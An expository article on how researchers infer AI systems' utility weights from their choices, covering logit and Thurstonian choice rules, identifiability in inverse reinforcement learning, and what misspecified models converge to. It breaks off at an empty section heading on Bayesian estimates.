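# Model misspecification when inferring an AI system's utility weights from its choices

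## How utility weights are inferred from an AI's choices

A utility weight measures how much one feature of an outcome counts in an agent's choices, relative to other features. Researchers now infer these weights for AI systems, mostly large language models, with methods that economists developed for human consumers. They present the system with many choices, record its answers, and estimate the weights that make those answers most likely. They may conclude that a diagnostic system treats one missed illness as equal to four false alarms, or that a travel assistant would pay about 850 Hong Kong dollars more per night for a room with access to the hotel's club.

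Researchers cannot infer an AI's utility weights from its choices alone. They also need a structural model, the full set of assumptions they fit to the choices. It has four parts: the form of the AI's utility function (the rule that gives each outcome a value), the AI's beliefs about its situation, the options open to it, and a choice rule that links the values of the options to the probability of picking each. Any of the four can be wrong. The model is misspecified when the process that produced the choices is not among those it allows. Non-identifiability is a separate problem in which several utility functions fit the same choices equally well, even with a correct model and unlimited data.

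### A diagnosis threshold

Suppose an AI reads patients' records and must answer "ill" or "not ill". Researchers give it several hundred records. For each one, they ask the AI how probable illness is and, in a separate conversation, ask for a diagnosis. They find that the AI answers "ill" whenever its stated probability exceeds 0.2, and "not ill" otherwise.

Write c_FP for the cost of a false positive (a false alarm) and c_FN for the cost of a false negative (a missed case), and let correct answers cost nothing. If the probability of illness is p, the answer "ill" has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, because it is a mistake only when the patient is healthy. The answer "not ill" has an expected cost of p × c_FN. An AI that minimises expected cost answers "ill" when the second quantity is larger than the first, which happens when

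p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

The observed threshold is 0.2, so c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN) = 0.2, which gives c_FN = 4 × c_FP. The researchers infer that the AI gives a missed case four times as much weight as a false alarm. A threshold of 0.5 would have meant equal weights.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied this procedure to four language models and four diagnostic tasks in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* Two of the tasks used real patient data on heart disease and diabetes. Their version included a third option, deferring the decision, with its own cost. Some of the same researchers then applied the two-option version to emergency triage in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026). They explain that a ten-to-one cost ratio in triage corresponds to sending a patient to the emergency department at any probability above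 about one in eleven.

### The four assumptions

The usual form of utility is additive. The value of an outcome x is the sum of its features, each multiplied by a weight:

U(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₙfₙ(x)

Here f₁(x) is the amount of the first feature in the outcome and w₁ is its weight. The diagnosis example has only two features, a false alarm and a missed case, with weights of −c_FP and −c_FN. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) asked language models to choose between hotel rooms that differed in seven features: view, floor, club access, minibar, guest smartphone, cancellation terms and price. Each model chose between 240 pairs of rooms for a user. In an additive utility, refundability adds the same value whether the room is cheap or expensive. If the AI cares about refunds only when the room is expensive, no weights can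 represent that unless the researchers add a feature that combines refundability and price.

Because most choices have uncertain results, an AI's choices depend on its beliefs as well as its utility weights. An AI that diagnoses illness at a reported probability of 0.2 may put a heavy weight on missed cases, or it may be acting on a higher probability than the one it reports. Yamin and colleagues note that the same choice fits different losses under different probabilities. They therefore use the elicited belief, which is the probability the AI reports when asked, in place of the probability it acts on. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), the group examined whether this substitution is sound on the same diagnostic tasks.

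Researchers usually write the list of options, but an AI can also decline to answer, ask for more tests or refer the case to someone else, and the researchers must decide whether to count such responses as options. This decision mattered a good deal in the diagnostic tasks. Under the plain prompt, some of the language models deferred in nearly every case, so an analysis limited to "ill" and "not ill" would have covered few of their decisions.

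That leaves the choice rule. Real answers do not switch cleanly from one diagnosis to the other at 0.2, and a language model may answer the same question differently on two occasions. Researchers therefore assume that better options are more probable without being certain. The commonest assumption is the logit rule, which the AI literature often calls the Boltzmann rule:

P(choose i) = exp(Uᵢ / s) / Σⱼ exp(Uⱼ / s)

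The sum runs over all options on the menu, and s is the amount of noise. When s is close to zero, the AI almost always takes the best option, and when s is very large, it picks at random. Many papers write the rule with a precision parameter, β = 1/s.

One can derive the rule by supposing that the AI adds a random disturbance to the utility of each option and then takes the highest total. The shape of the disturbance decides the formula. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) sets out, disturbances from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve) lead to the logit rule, and disturbances from a normal distribution lead to the Thurstonian model. In a Thurstonian model the utility of an option x is a draw from a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and the probability that x beats y is

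P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 1, x wins about 76 per cent of the time. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used this form for language models' choices between states of the world.

The logit rule is especially appealing for language models because it matches how they choose tokens (words or parts of words). A language model scores every possible next token, divides the scores by a setting called temperature, and draws a token with exactly the probabilities in the formula above. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) therefore read utilities directly from the scores for "A" and "B", with temperature in the place of s. This match does not guarantee that the scores follow a stable utility for the things that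 A and B stand for, and Buchanan and Foster found that moving an option to another place on the menu could change its score. Some of the smaller language models that Reusens and colleagues tested kept picking the first room offered, whatever it was like. Fitting a logit to such answers gives nonsense (in some cases a preference for higher prices), and the researchers left those language models out of their results.

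### Why only ratios have a meaning

If all the weights in a logit model double and the noise scale s doubles too, the choice probabilities stay the same, because the formula divides each utility by s. The probabilities in the Thurstonian model are also unchanged when the means and standard deviations grow by a common factor. Researchers therefore cannot distinguish a large weight with a lot of noise from a small weight with little noise, however many choices they observe. Adding a constant to the utility of every option also leaves the probabilities unchanged.

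In the diagnosis example, the point where the AI switches from one answer to the other determines the ratio of the costs, and the sharpness of the switch determines their size relative to the noise, but neither determines their absolute size. With c_FP = 1, c_FN = 4 and s = 1, the logit rule gives the answer "ill" a probability of 50 per cent when p is 0.2 and 62 per cent when p is 0.3. Costs of 10 and 40 with s = 10 give the same probabilities. With s = 1, those costs still give 50 per cent at 0.2, but 99 per cent at 0.3.

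Raw utility weights are not directly comparable between AI systems, because their size depends partly on how much of each system's choices the logit model attributes to noise. In the hotel study, the fitted weight on club access was 1.94 for Llama 3.3 70B and 9.94 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the weight on price was −1.17 for Llama and −13.25 for Gemini. Gemini's raw weights are larger mainly because the model explains its choices more completely. Systems can instead be compared by willingness to pay, which is one kind of exchange rate, the quantity of one good that a fitted utility function treats as equal to a given quantity of another. Dividing each system's club weight by the size of its price weight, and converting back to the original units, gives a willingness to pay of 1,874 Hong Kong dollars a night for Llama and 849 for Gemini. Human guests in an earlier survey had valued the club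 at 437 dollars.

Ratios can also mislead, because they grow without limit as the denominator approaches zero. When Reusens and colleagues added to the prompt that the user's company was paying for everything, Gemini's estimated willingness to pay for the club was $92,562 a night, in a hotel whose most expensive room cost $3,200. This probably means that price had almost stopped affecting Gemini's choices. When the user had a student's budget, Gemini took the cheaper room every time, so its choices contained no trade-off from which the researchers could estimate weights.

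The scale is arbitrary, so each study must fix it by convention. Yamin and colleagues set the noise to 1 and report only cost ratios. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) makes the absolute values of its main weights add up to 1 and estimates the precision separately. The two conventions carry the same information, but their raw numbers are not comparable.

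### Choices that come in sequence

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) applies the same reasoning to agents whose actions change the situation they face next. In the standard set-up, which Skalse and Abate (2024) describe in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the agent takes an action in its current state, and fixed probabilities determine the next state. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and a policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent also has a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, that shrinks later rewards, so a sequence of steps is worth R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward two steps away counts for 81 per cent of the same reward now. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given a reward function, whereas IRL infers the reward function from an observed policy. To do this,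 IRL needs a behavioural model, the part of the structural model that turns a given reward function into choices. Some IRL methods assume that the agent acts optimally. Others use the Boltzmann rule, replacing the utility of an action with the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes that action and acts optimally from then on. The diagnosis example is the simplest case of this set-up, with only one step.

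When the AI makes a sequence of choices, the behavioural model needs more assumptions that could be wrong, including how far ahead the AI looks and what it expects to happen. Abels and colleagues had language models play games of up to five rounds in which players could pay into a common pot. A small contribution might reflect a low weight on the other player's earnings, but it might also come from planning only one round ahead or discounting the benefits of later rounds.

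### Who infers weights from language models, and why

Asking an AI for its utility weights would be simpler than inferring them from its choices, but no language model that Yamin and colleagues studied described its own trade-offs accurately. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the stated weights predicted 24 per cent of its diagnostic decisions, while weights fitted to its choices accounted for 82 per cent. This comparison somewhat favours the fitted weights, because the researchers estimated them from those same decisions. For Llama 4 Scout, the fitted weights did only slightly better than the stated ones (61 per cent against 55).

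In medicine, weights are inferred to find out what kind of mistake a system is making. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported in 2026 that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, sent fewer than half of the patients with true emergencies to an emergency department. The service reportedly ran on GPT-5-mini, and Yamin and colleagues found that this model's probability estimates separated emergencies from other cases very well. They concluded that much of the failure came from the weights, as if the system put too much weight on avoiding unnecessary referrals, and that an instruction about priorities could correct part of it. Better medical knowledge would have been the wrong remedy for that part. The weights did not explain the whole failure, because the service caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's estimates would have allowed at the same rate of false alarms.

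Economists and marketing researchers worry instead that people are handing purchases and investments to AI agents without knowing whose tastes the agents will apply. Buchanan and Foster estimated attitudes to risk in twelve language models and found that all were risk-averse, but to different degrees, so an investor's portfolio would depend on which company's product chose it. Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, collect similar work on discounts, waiting times and walking distances, and propose treating this work as a new branch of consumer theory.

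Other researchers use the weights to compare AI systems with people. In *XChoice*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave five language models the age, education, earnings and other characteristics of 4,307 respondents to the American Time Use Survey, and had the models divide each person's day between work, leisure, sleep and everything else. They fitted the same utility model to the real days and to the generated ones. For work, the weights for Claude 3.7 pointed in much the same direction as the human weights (a cosine similarity of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement). The weights for Qwen 2.5 pointed away from the human weights in all three activities compared. Checking the weights can also reveal errors that don't show up in overall accuracy. In the survey, being Black was associated with more time in each of the three activities relative to the remaining category, and most of the language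 models shrank or reversed that pattern.

AI safety researchers want to know what a system has come to value through training, whether or not anyone intended it. Mazeika and colleagues propose tracking these values as language models grow more capable. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) use IRL to infer such values. Prompts are the states, the language model's replies are the actions, and the reward is a weighted sum of features of the reply. The researchers tested the method on language models they had trained to be less toxic, so they knew the reward they were trying to recover.

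A few researchers also study AI systems' preferences in case those systems have interests that deserve protection. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) combines a language model's stated preferences with tests of its behaviour. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, includes task preferences in the welfare assessments it publishes with new models, according to *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026). In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had twenty language models choose between pairs of tasks and then carry out the one they had picked. They fitted a logit model with an extra term for any tendency to favour the option in a particular position. Several of the language models had a strong position bias, which without the extra term would have appeared in the fit as noise or as a preference for the tasks themselves.

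## Missing information and wrong assumptions as two different failures

Researchers who infer a cost ratio of four from an AI's diagnoses can go wrong through non-identifiability or misspecification, which Skalse and Abate define separately. Let f be the behavioural model, so that f(R) is the behaviour it predicts for an agent with reward function R. The reward is non-identifiable, or ambiguous, when two different reward functions R₁ and R₂ give f(R₁) = f(R₂). The model is misspecified when some other process g produced the behaviour, but the researchers still look for a reward function R for which f(R) matches it.

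The diagnosis example can produce all four combinations. In every cell of the table below, the AI minimises its expected cost exactly, and the researchers assume it acts on the probability of illness it reports.

| | Records cover all probabilities, so the data identify one ratio | No record has a reported probability below 0.3, so the data do not identify a ratio |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right:** the AI acts on the probability it reports, and its true ratio is 4 | The AI switches to "ill" at 0.2. The researchers infer a ratio of 4, which is correct. | The AI answers "ill" every time. Every ratio above about 2.3 fits, including the true one. |
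| **Model wrong:** the AI acts on a probability of 0.5 when it reports 0.2, and its true ratio is 1 | The AI switches to "ill" at a reported 0.2. The researchers infer a ratio of 4, which is false. | The AI answers "ill" every time. Every ratio above about 2.3 fits, but the true ratio does not. |

If the records include no probabilities below 0.3, thousands more like them would not narrow the range of possible utility ratios, but a few records with lower probabilities would. If the records cover all the probabilities but the model is wrong, more data make the researchers more confident in a false ratio. The AI's choices are the same whether the model is right or wrong, so to tell which it is, the researchers would need other evidence about the probabilities the AI acts on.

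### Models that fit any behaviour

A good fit supports a model only if a wrong model would have fitted badly. In the diagnosis example, every threshold between 0 and 1 corresponds to some positive cost ratio, so the model fits any threshold the researchers find, whatever caused it. It would fit badly only if the AI had no single threshold, for instance if it answered "ill" at a probability of 0.3 and "not ill" at 0.4.

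Skalse and Abate point out that IRL with an unrestricted reward function and the Boltzmann rule can reproduce every policy that gives each action some positive probability. If each action's value is set to the logarithm of its probability, the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 turns these values back into the original probabilities. Subtracting the discounted value of what the agent can expect next from each action's value gives the immediate reward. If an AI picks whichever of two options comes first 70 per cent of the time, this procedure assigns an extra value of 0.85 (the logarithm of 0.7/0.3) to coming first. The fit is perfect, but it would be for any other such policy, so it is no evidence that the AI is pursuing anything.

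Behaviour can contradict a model only if the model restricts the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, examine one such restriction, that the reward depends on the state and never on the action. Such a reward can explain a policy only if a system of equations has a solution. The system usually has far more equations than unknowns, so most arbitrary policies would have no such explanation. But a restriction that behaviour can contradict may also be false without the researchers noticing, so they cannot eliminate either missing information or wrong assumptions without risking the other.

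### Changes to a reward that leave behaviour unchanged

Suppose the behavioural model is right and the data are unlimited. Some ambiguity usually remains. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, described it for several kinds of data, including demonstrations and comparisons between sequences of actions. Skalse and Abate go on to work out exactly what remains under the three commonest behavioural models. They use three ways of changing a reward function R(s, a, s′), which gives the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. (In this notation s is a state and no longer the amount of noise.)

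Potential shaping attaches a number Φ to each state and changes the reward as follows:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A coding agent with a discount factor of 0.9 can run tests before it submits its work. If a shaping term is added to its reward, with a potential of 10 for the state "tests run" and zero for every other state, the agent gains 0.9 × 10 = 9 when it enters that state and loses 10 when it leaves one step later. After discounting, that loss counts as 9, so the two cancel and the agent has no new reason to run the tests or to skip them. Its behaviour therefore can't reveal whether it values running tests for its own sake.

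S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same. Suppose the agent sends a request that succeeds half the time. A reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure has the same expected value as a reward of 5 for both. S′-redistribution can also assign any reward to results that never happen.

Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number.

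Under the Boltzmann rule, potential shaping and S′-redistribution are the only changes to the reward that leave behaviour unchanged. The same is true of the maximum-causal-entropy model, in which the agent maximises its discounted reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. Unlike a Boltzmann agent, this agent allows for its own later randomness when it values an action. Scaling the reward changes behaviour in both models, because larger rewards make choices less random. This assumes that the amount of noise is known. For most AI systems, researchers must estimate the noise as well, and then they can't distinguish larger rewards from less noise.

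If the researchers assume that the agent always acts optimally, all three changes, and many others, leave its behaviour the same. The agent's choices reveal only the best action in each state, so the other actions could have any lower value. An agent choosing once between actions worth 10, 9 and 0 behaves like one for which the same actions are worth 10, 1 and 5. Researchers can infer more with the noisy models because these relate the frequency of each mistake to the utility it loses. The extra information is only as reliable as the assumption about how the agent makes mistakes.

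The ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same, since two reward functions that differ only by these three changes rank all policies in the same order. But suppose the environment changes so that the request succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Sending it is then worth 9 to an agent that gets 10 for success and 0 for failure, but still 5 to an agent that gets 5 either way. Given an alternative worth 7, the first agent would now send the request and the second would not, although they had behaved identically before. Skalse and Abate prove that IRL with any of these three models cannot guarantee a reward function with the right optimal policy once the transition probabilities differ from those in the original environment. The same is true if the discount factor differs, except in environments where the agent's actions don't affect what happens next.

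In single choices such as diagnoses, potential shaping only adds the same constant to every option, so it creates less ambiguity. S′-redistribution would still be a problem if the costs could differ between patients. For one patient with a 20 per cent probability of illness, many combinations of costs give the same expected cost for the answer "ill". The researchers avoid this ambiguity by assuming that the same two costs apply to every patient. If the AI in fact gives more weight to missed cases in children, that assumption makes the model misspecified.

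### When the behavioural model is unknown too

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer who tries to avoid misspecification by assuming nothing about how an agent turns rewards into choices cannot infer the agent's reward, even if the observer prefers simple explanations. They wrote about human preferences, but most of the argument applies to any agent.

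They start by assuming the observer knows the agent's policy π perfectly, meaning what the agent would do in every possible situation. They use the word planner for whatever turns a reward function into a policy, so the planner contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. A planner p and a reward function R together explain the policy if p(R) = π.

Behaviour alone does not rule out any reward function. For every reward function R, a planner that ignores R and always outputs the observed policy π explains the behaviour perfectly. For example, the AI that answers "ill" when the probability of illness is above 0.2 may want to avoid mistakes, count a missed case as four false alarms, and choose the option that best serves this aim. It may instead want to make mistakes, weighted in the same way, and always choose the option that serves that aim worst. Or it may have no goal and just follow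 the rule "answer 'ill' above 0.2". All three readings predict the same answer for every patient, so further observation cannot distinguish between them.

People usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A program that describes any successful pair can produce π with one more instruction, which applies the planner to the reward, so no successful pair can be much simpler than π itself. But some trivial pairs can be built from π with very little extra code, so they are always among the simplest explanations. One combines a reward of zero for everything with a planner that always outputs π. Another combines a reward of 1 for doing whatever π does and 0 for anything else with a planner that takes the largest immediate reward.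 A third negates both the planner and the reward of the second.

Flipping the signs of both the planner and the reward function also works for sensible explanations. The planner −p does with any reward function what p would do with the negative of that function. If p and R explain the policy, so do −p and −R, and the program is hardly any longer. An observer who relies on simplicity will therefore find it hard to distinguish an agent's goal from its opposite.

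Armstrong and Mindermann complete the argument with a conjecture that the explanation people would consider reasonable is more complex than the trivial ones. They note that a reasonable account of a person must specify how strong each bias is, for example why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that judgements about what is rational differ between cultures, and even within one person from one occasion to the next, so the policy alone is unlikely to determine them. If the conjecture is right, favouring simple explanations leads the observer away from the reasonable one. They conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what the agent may want or how it may reason, which observation cannot supply.

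### Objections and ways out

The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language specifically so that the reasonable explanation has the shortest code. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and limit their claim to languages that can express basic operations, such as negation or finding the largest number, in short programs. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, so this part of the argument rests on intuition, though the intuition seems fair.

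Others have proposed different measures of simplicity. One could count a program's running time as well as its length, which seems to penalise a reward function that has to run the whole policy to evaluate each action. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that a planner that ignores its reward takes no longer to run than the policy, and that programmers could rewrite the other trivial pairs to run almost as fast. One could also require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, which rules out the trivial pairs but not mixtures that use one of them in some situations and another in the rest.

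The conjecture is easier to doubt than the proofs, which show only that the trivial pairs are within a fixed number of bits of the simplest explanation. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so an advantage of ten bits would make one explanation about a thousand times more probable than another. If an agent computed its actions from a stored reward function, the true pair might be the shortest, and the prior would then give it the highest probability. Armstrong and Mindermann's evidence against this comes from human psychology, so it does not settle the question for AI systems, which may be organised quite differently.

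Looking inside the agent might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice calling Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want to win money and judge from the cards that she has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confident manner that he has the better hand. These goals are opposites, but both lead her to call. An observer who could read her algorithm might see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But the observer would need a further assumption about which of her internal variables represents the cards.

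Two fairly modest assumptions exclude the readings of the diagnostic AI that seem absurd. If the AI is more likely to choose better options than worse ones, it cannot be trying to make mistakes and failing. If at least some outcomes matter to it and affect its choices, it is not following a rule without a goal. The logit rule includes the first assumption, and researchers make the second when they interpret the fitted weights as values. Both could be false of a particular system, such as a language model that picks whichever option comes first. Some researchers instead assume that an agent has certain biases, such as short-sighted planning, and estimate these together with its preferences.

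### Recovering a reward from several environments

Once researchers have settled on a behavioural model, they can remove much of the remaining ambiguity by varying the agent's circumstances. Cao and colleagues show how this works for maximum-causal-entropy agents. They begin with a formula for every reward function that fits a given policy. Choose any function v that attaches a number to each state, and let

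R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

Here λ is the amount of noise, T(s′|s, a) is the probability of moving from s to s′ after action a, and the sum runs over all next states. An agent with this reward function follows exactly the policy π, and v(s) is the total value it expects from state s onwards. The policy gives no information about v. With ten states and five actions, a reward function has 50 numbers. The policy determines 40 of them and leaves ten free.

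Some methods fill this gap with an assumption. Cao and colleagues observe that many IRL methods in effect treat v as constant, which assumes that the agent cares only about immediate reward. These methods produce a single reward function, but it will be wrong if the agent looks ahead. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from a version of the same formula and narrows the possible rewards with prior assumptions about their sparsity and rank.

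Observing choices made under a second discount factor can replace such assumptions with data. Suppose an agent chooses between an option that gives reward x now and y one step later, and an option that gives no reward. With λ = 1 and discount factor γ, the log odds of the agent taking the first option are x + γy. An agent with γ = 0.9 takes it 87 per cent of the time, so x + 0.9y = 1.9, which many pairs of values satisfy. If another agent with the same rewards and γ = 0.5 takes it 82 per cent of the time, then x + 0.5y = 1.5, and the only solution to both equations is x = 1 and y = 1.

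Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Given the policies of two agents with the same reward function but sufficiently different discount factors or transition probabilities, either no reward function fits both policies or the one that does is unique up to an added constant. They tested this on a randomly generated problem with ten states and five actions. The rewards they fitted to a single policy with a discount factor of 0.95 reproduced the agent's behaviour almost perfectly but did not match the true reward function. When they added a policy with a discount factor of 0.25, they recovered the true rewards up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

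Observing choices in two environments can identify the true reward function only if the environments differ in the right way. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that no observer can tell the true reward function from another one if potential shaping can turn the first into the second in both environments, with a different shaping in each.

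A single agent may be enough if it acts for a known number of steps and its reward function stays the same throughout. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) analysed this case for deterministic environments, and Cao and colleagues extended the analysis to stochastic ones. The agent considers future rewards on every step except the last, so the changing number of steps left has much the same effect as a second discount factor. The environment must still allow enough variety. In a negotiation that strictly alternates between making an offer and answering one, with γ = 0.9, adding 9 to the reward for every offer and subtracting 10 from the reward for every answer has no effect on behaviour, because the two always cancel. The observer therefore can't tell which activity the agent prefers. This kind of cancellation no longer works if the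 agent can return to its starting point in either two steps or three and can reach every state from there.

All these results assume that the behavioural model is right. In the example with two discount factors, suppose the researchers think the second agent's discount factor is 0.7 when it is really 0.5. They will solve x + 0.7y = 1.5 together with x + 0.9y = 1.9, and get x = 0.1 and y = 2. This answer is unique and fits both agents perfectly, but it puts the immediate reward at a tenth of its true value. Later theorems on the sensitivity of IRL show how general this danger is. With more observations than unknowns, a mistake like this can leave the equations without a solution. The researchers would then know that some assumption is wrong, but not which one.

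The agents must also share a reward function, which *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) assumes as well. This assumption is doubtful for language models. Researchers change the rules of a language model's game by changing the prompt, and a new prompt may change the model's utility weights as well as its situation. In the hotel study, for example, a sentence about who was paying almost removed the effect of price on Gemini's choices. Extra environments also can't answer Armstrong and Mindermann's objection, because in every environment an agent that pursues −R as badly as possible behaves like one that pursues R rationally.

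## What a wrong model's estimates converge to

When researchers fit a wrong model, the estimates still converge to a definite set of weights as the AI answers more questions. Statisticians call this set the pseudo-true value. At these weights, the wrong model's choice probabilities are closest to the AI's real ones. What the weights reveal about the AI depends on how one measures closeness and on which questions the researchers asked.

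### The closest wrong model

Most researchers fit choice models by maximum likelihood, which selects the weights that make the observed answers most probable. Halbert White's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982) is the standard account of what this method does when the model is wrong. The estimates converge to the weights that minimise the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the model from the true choice probabilities. For a single question, let P(i) be the true probability that the AI picks option i, and let Q_w(i) be the probability that the model gives it under weights w. The divergence is

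D(P‖Q_w) = Σᵢ P(i) log( P(i) / Q_w(i) )

The divergence is the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's true probability and the model's probability for it, averaged over the answers the AI gives. It is zero if the model has every probability right and positive otherwise. If the AI picks option A 70 per cent of the time and the model predicts 60 per cent, the divergence is 0.022. If the model predicts 90 per cent, its error is twice as large, but the divergence is 0.154, seven times as large. With many questions, the pseudo-true value minimises the average divergence, in which each question counts in proportion to how often the researchers ask it.

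The Stanford lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) outline the proof. As answers accumulate, the average log-probability that the model gives them approaches its expected value. That expected value equals a constant minus the divergence, so the weights that maximise the likelihood converge to those that minimise the divergence.

Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, notes that the penalty grows without limit as the model's probability for an observed answer approaches zero, so the measure is especially sensitive to answers the model rates as nearly impossible. If the AI gives an odd answer 1 per cent of the time and the model predicts 0.01 per cent, the divergence is 0.036. If the AI is evenly split between two answers and the model predicts 60 per cent for one of them, the divergence is only 0.020. A few slips by the AI on easy questions can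 therefore move the weights more than a substantial error in the model's predictions on close ones.

### How the choice of questions determines the weights

Suppose an AI compares health programmes by the number of patients treated, N, and the dollars saved, M. Its true utility is

U = ln(N) + 0.01M

and it chooses by the logit rule with a noise scale of 1. Because of the logarithm, each extra patient adds less than the one before. The researchers assume instead that every patient adds the same amount. They fit aN + bM and report the ratio a/b as the number of dollars the AI would give up per patient.

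One laboratory uses only programmes that treat 1 patient or 10. Treating 10 patients instead of 1 adds ln(10), or 2.303, to the true utility. The linear model divides this increase equally among the nine extra patients, so a is 0.256. With b at its true value of 0.01, the ratio a/b is 25.6 dollars per patient. Another laboratory uses only programmes that treat 100 patients or 1,000. The true utility again rises by 2.303, but the linear model divides the increase among 900 extra patients, so a/b is about 26 cents per patient.

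Both models fit perfectly, because a straight line can pass through any two points. Each laboratory could collect a million answers without finding a discrepancy, although their results differ by a factor of 100. Andrews, Chen and Tecchio (2025), in *The purpose of an estimator is what it does*, give a similar example from causal inference, where the treatment has only two levels and so the data can hardly contradict a linear model. They distinguish statistical misspecification, where the model cannot match the data, from econometric misspecification, where it gives the wrong relationship between the data and the quantity of interest. If the aim is to predict choices at other patient numbers, both laboratories' models are econometrically but not statistically misspecified.

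The two ratios are averages of the rate at which the AI actually trades patients for money, which is 100/N dollars per patient at N patients. This rate falls from 100 dollars to 10 as N goes from 1 to 10, and averages 25.6 over that range. Between 100 and 1,000 patients, it averages 0.256. Andrews, Chen and Tecchio describe the same behaviour in ordinary linear regression, where the slope is a weighted average of local effects and the weights depend on which levels are common in the data. Using an average outside its range gives wrong predictions. At 25.6 dollars each, the 900 patients between 100 and 1,000 would be worth about 23,000 dollars, but the AI would give up only 230 dollars for them. This AI has no single true rate of dollars per patient. Andrews, Chen and Tecchio argue more generally that it makes little sense to look for the true value of a preference parameter outside the functional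 form that defines it.

With a third level of N, the linear model no longer fits. Suppose that in half the questions the AI can save money by treating 1 patient instead of 10, and in the other half by treating 10 instead of 100. The saving is 130 dollars or 330 dollars, equally often. In both halves, the AI chooses to treat more patients 73 per cent of the time when the saving is 130 dollars and 27 per cent of the time when it is 330. The linear model would need a ratio of 25.6 to match the choices between 1 and 10 patients, and a ratio of 2.56 to match those between 10 and 100.

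The weights that minimise the divergence give a ratio of about 2.8 dollars per patient. If the researchers instead devote nine tenths of the questions to the choice between 1 and 10 patients, the ratio rises to about 4.5, although the AI has not changed. Both results are closer to 2.56 than to 25.6 because the model multiplies any error in *a* by only 9 patients in the choice between 1 and 10, but by 90 in the other kind of question.

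The weight on money is also wrong, even though the researchers' assumption about money was right. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, the estimate of b is 0.0031 instead of 0.01. Answers that don't fit the linear model count as noise, which shrinks the weights. For the choice between 10 patients and 1 patient with 130 dollars saved, the model predicts that the AI will choose the 10 patients 42 per cent of the time, but it actually does so 73 per cent of the time. Researchers would notice the problem if they compared the model's predictions with the answers, but they couldn't detect it from the ratio alone.

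### What the error bars measure

A standard error measures how much an estimate would vary if the researchers repeated the same test on the same AI. It shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so four times as many answers halve it. But the estimates converge to the pseudo-true value, so as the two laboratories with two-level designs collect more data, one becomes increasingly certain of 25.6 and the other of 0.256.

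If the model does not fit, the usual error bars also have the wrong width. In a model with one weight and n independent answers, the variance of the estimate is approximately

V / (H² × n)

H measures how sharply the expected log-likelihood curves around its peak, and V measures how much the slope of the log-likelihood varies from answer to answer. If the model is right, V equals H and the formula reduces to 1/(H × n), which most statistical software reports by default. V and H generally differ under a wrong model, and White's "sandwich" formula estimates both from the data.

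In a logit model, the default and sandwich formulas differ because of the squared gap between an answer (1 or 0) and its predicted probability. For the question about 10 patients and a saving of 130 dollars, the fitted model gives a probability of 42 per cent. If that were right, the squared gap would average 0.24, the variance of an answer with that probability. The real average is 0.29 because the prediction is off. The default formula uses 0.24, and the sandwich formula uses 0.29.

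Andrews, Chen and Tecchio recommend sandwich error bars because they have no downside in large samples if the model is right. But the sandwich formula changes only the width of the error bars, not the estimate. *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson, 2026) quotes White's own warning that the estimator "may or may not be consistent for particular parameters of interest".

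The pseudo-true value also depends on the estimation method. Methods that agree in large samples when the model is right can converge to different values when it is wrong, and Andrews, Chen and Tecchio conclude that such methods estimate different things. *Inference in Dynamic Discrete Choice Problems under Local Misspecification* (2016) reports the same for dynamic discrete choice models, which economists use much as AI researchers use IRL. Two research groups with the same wrong model and the same unlimited record of an AI's behaviour could therefore reach different estimates of its utility weights.

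### Bayesian estimates

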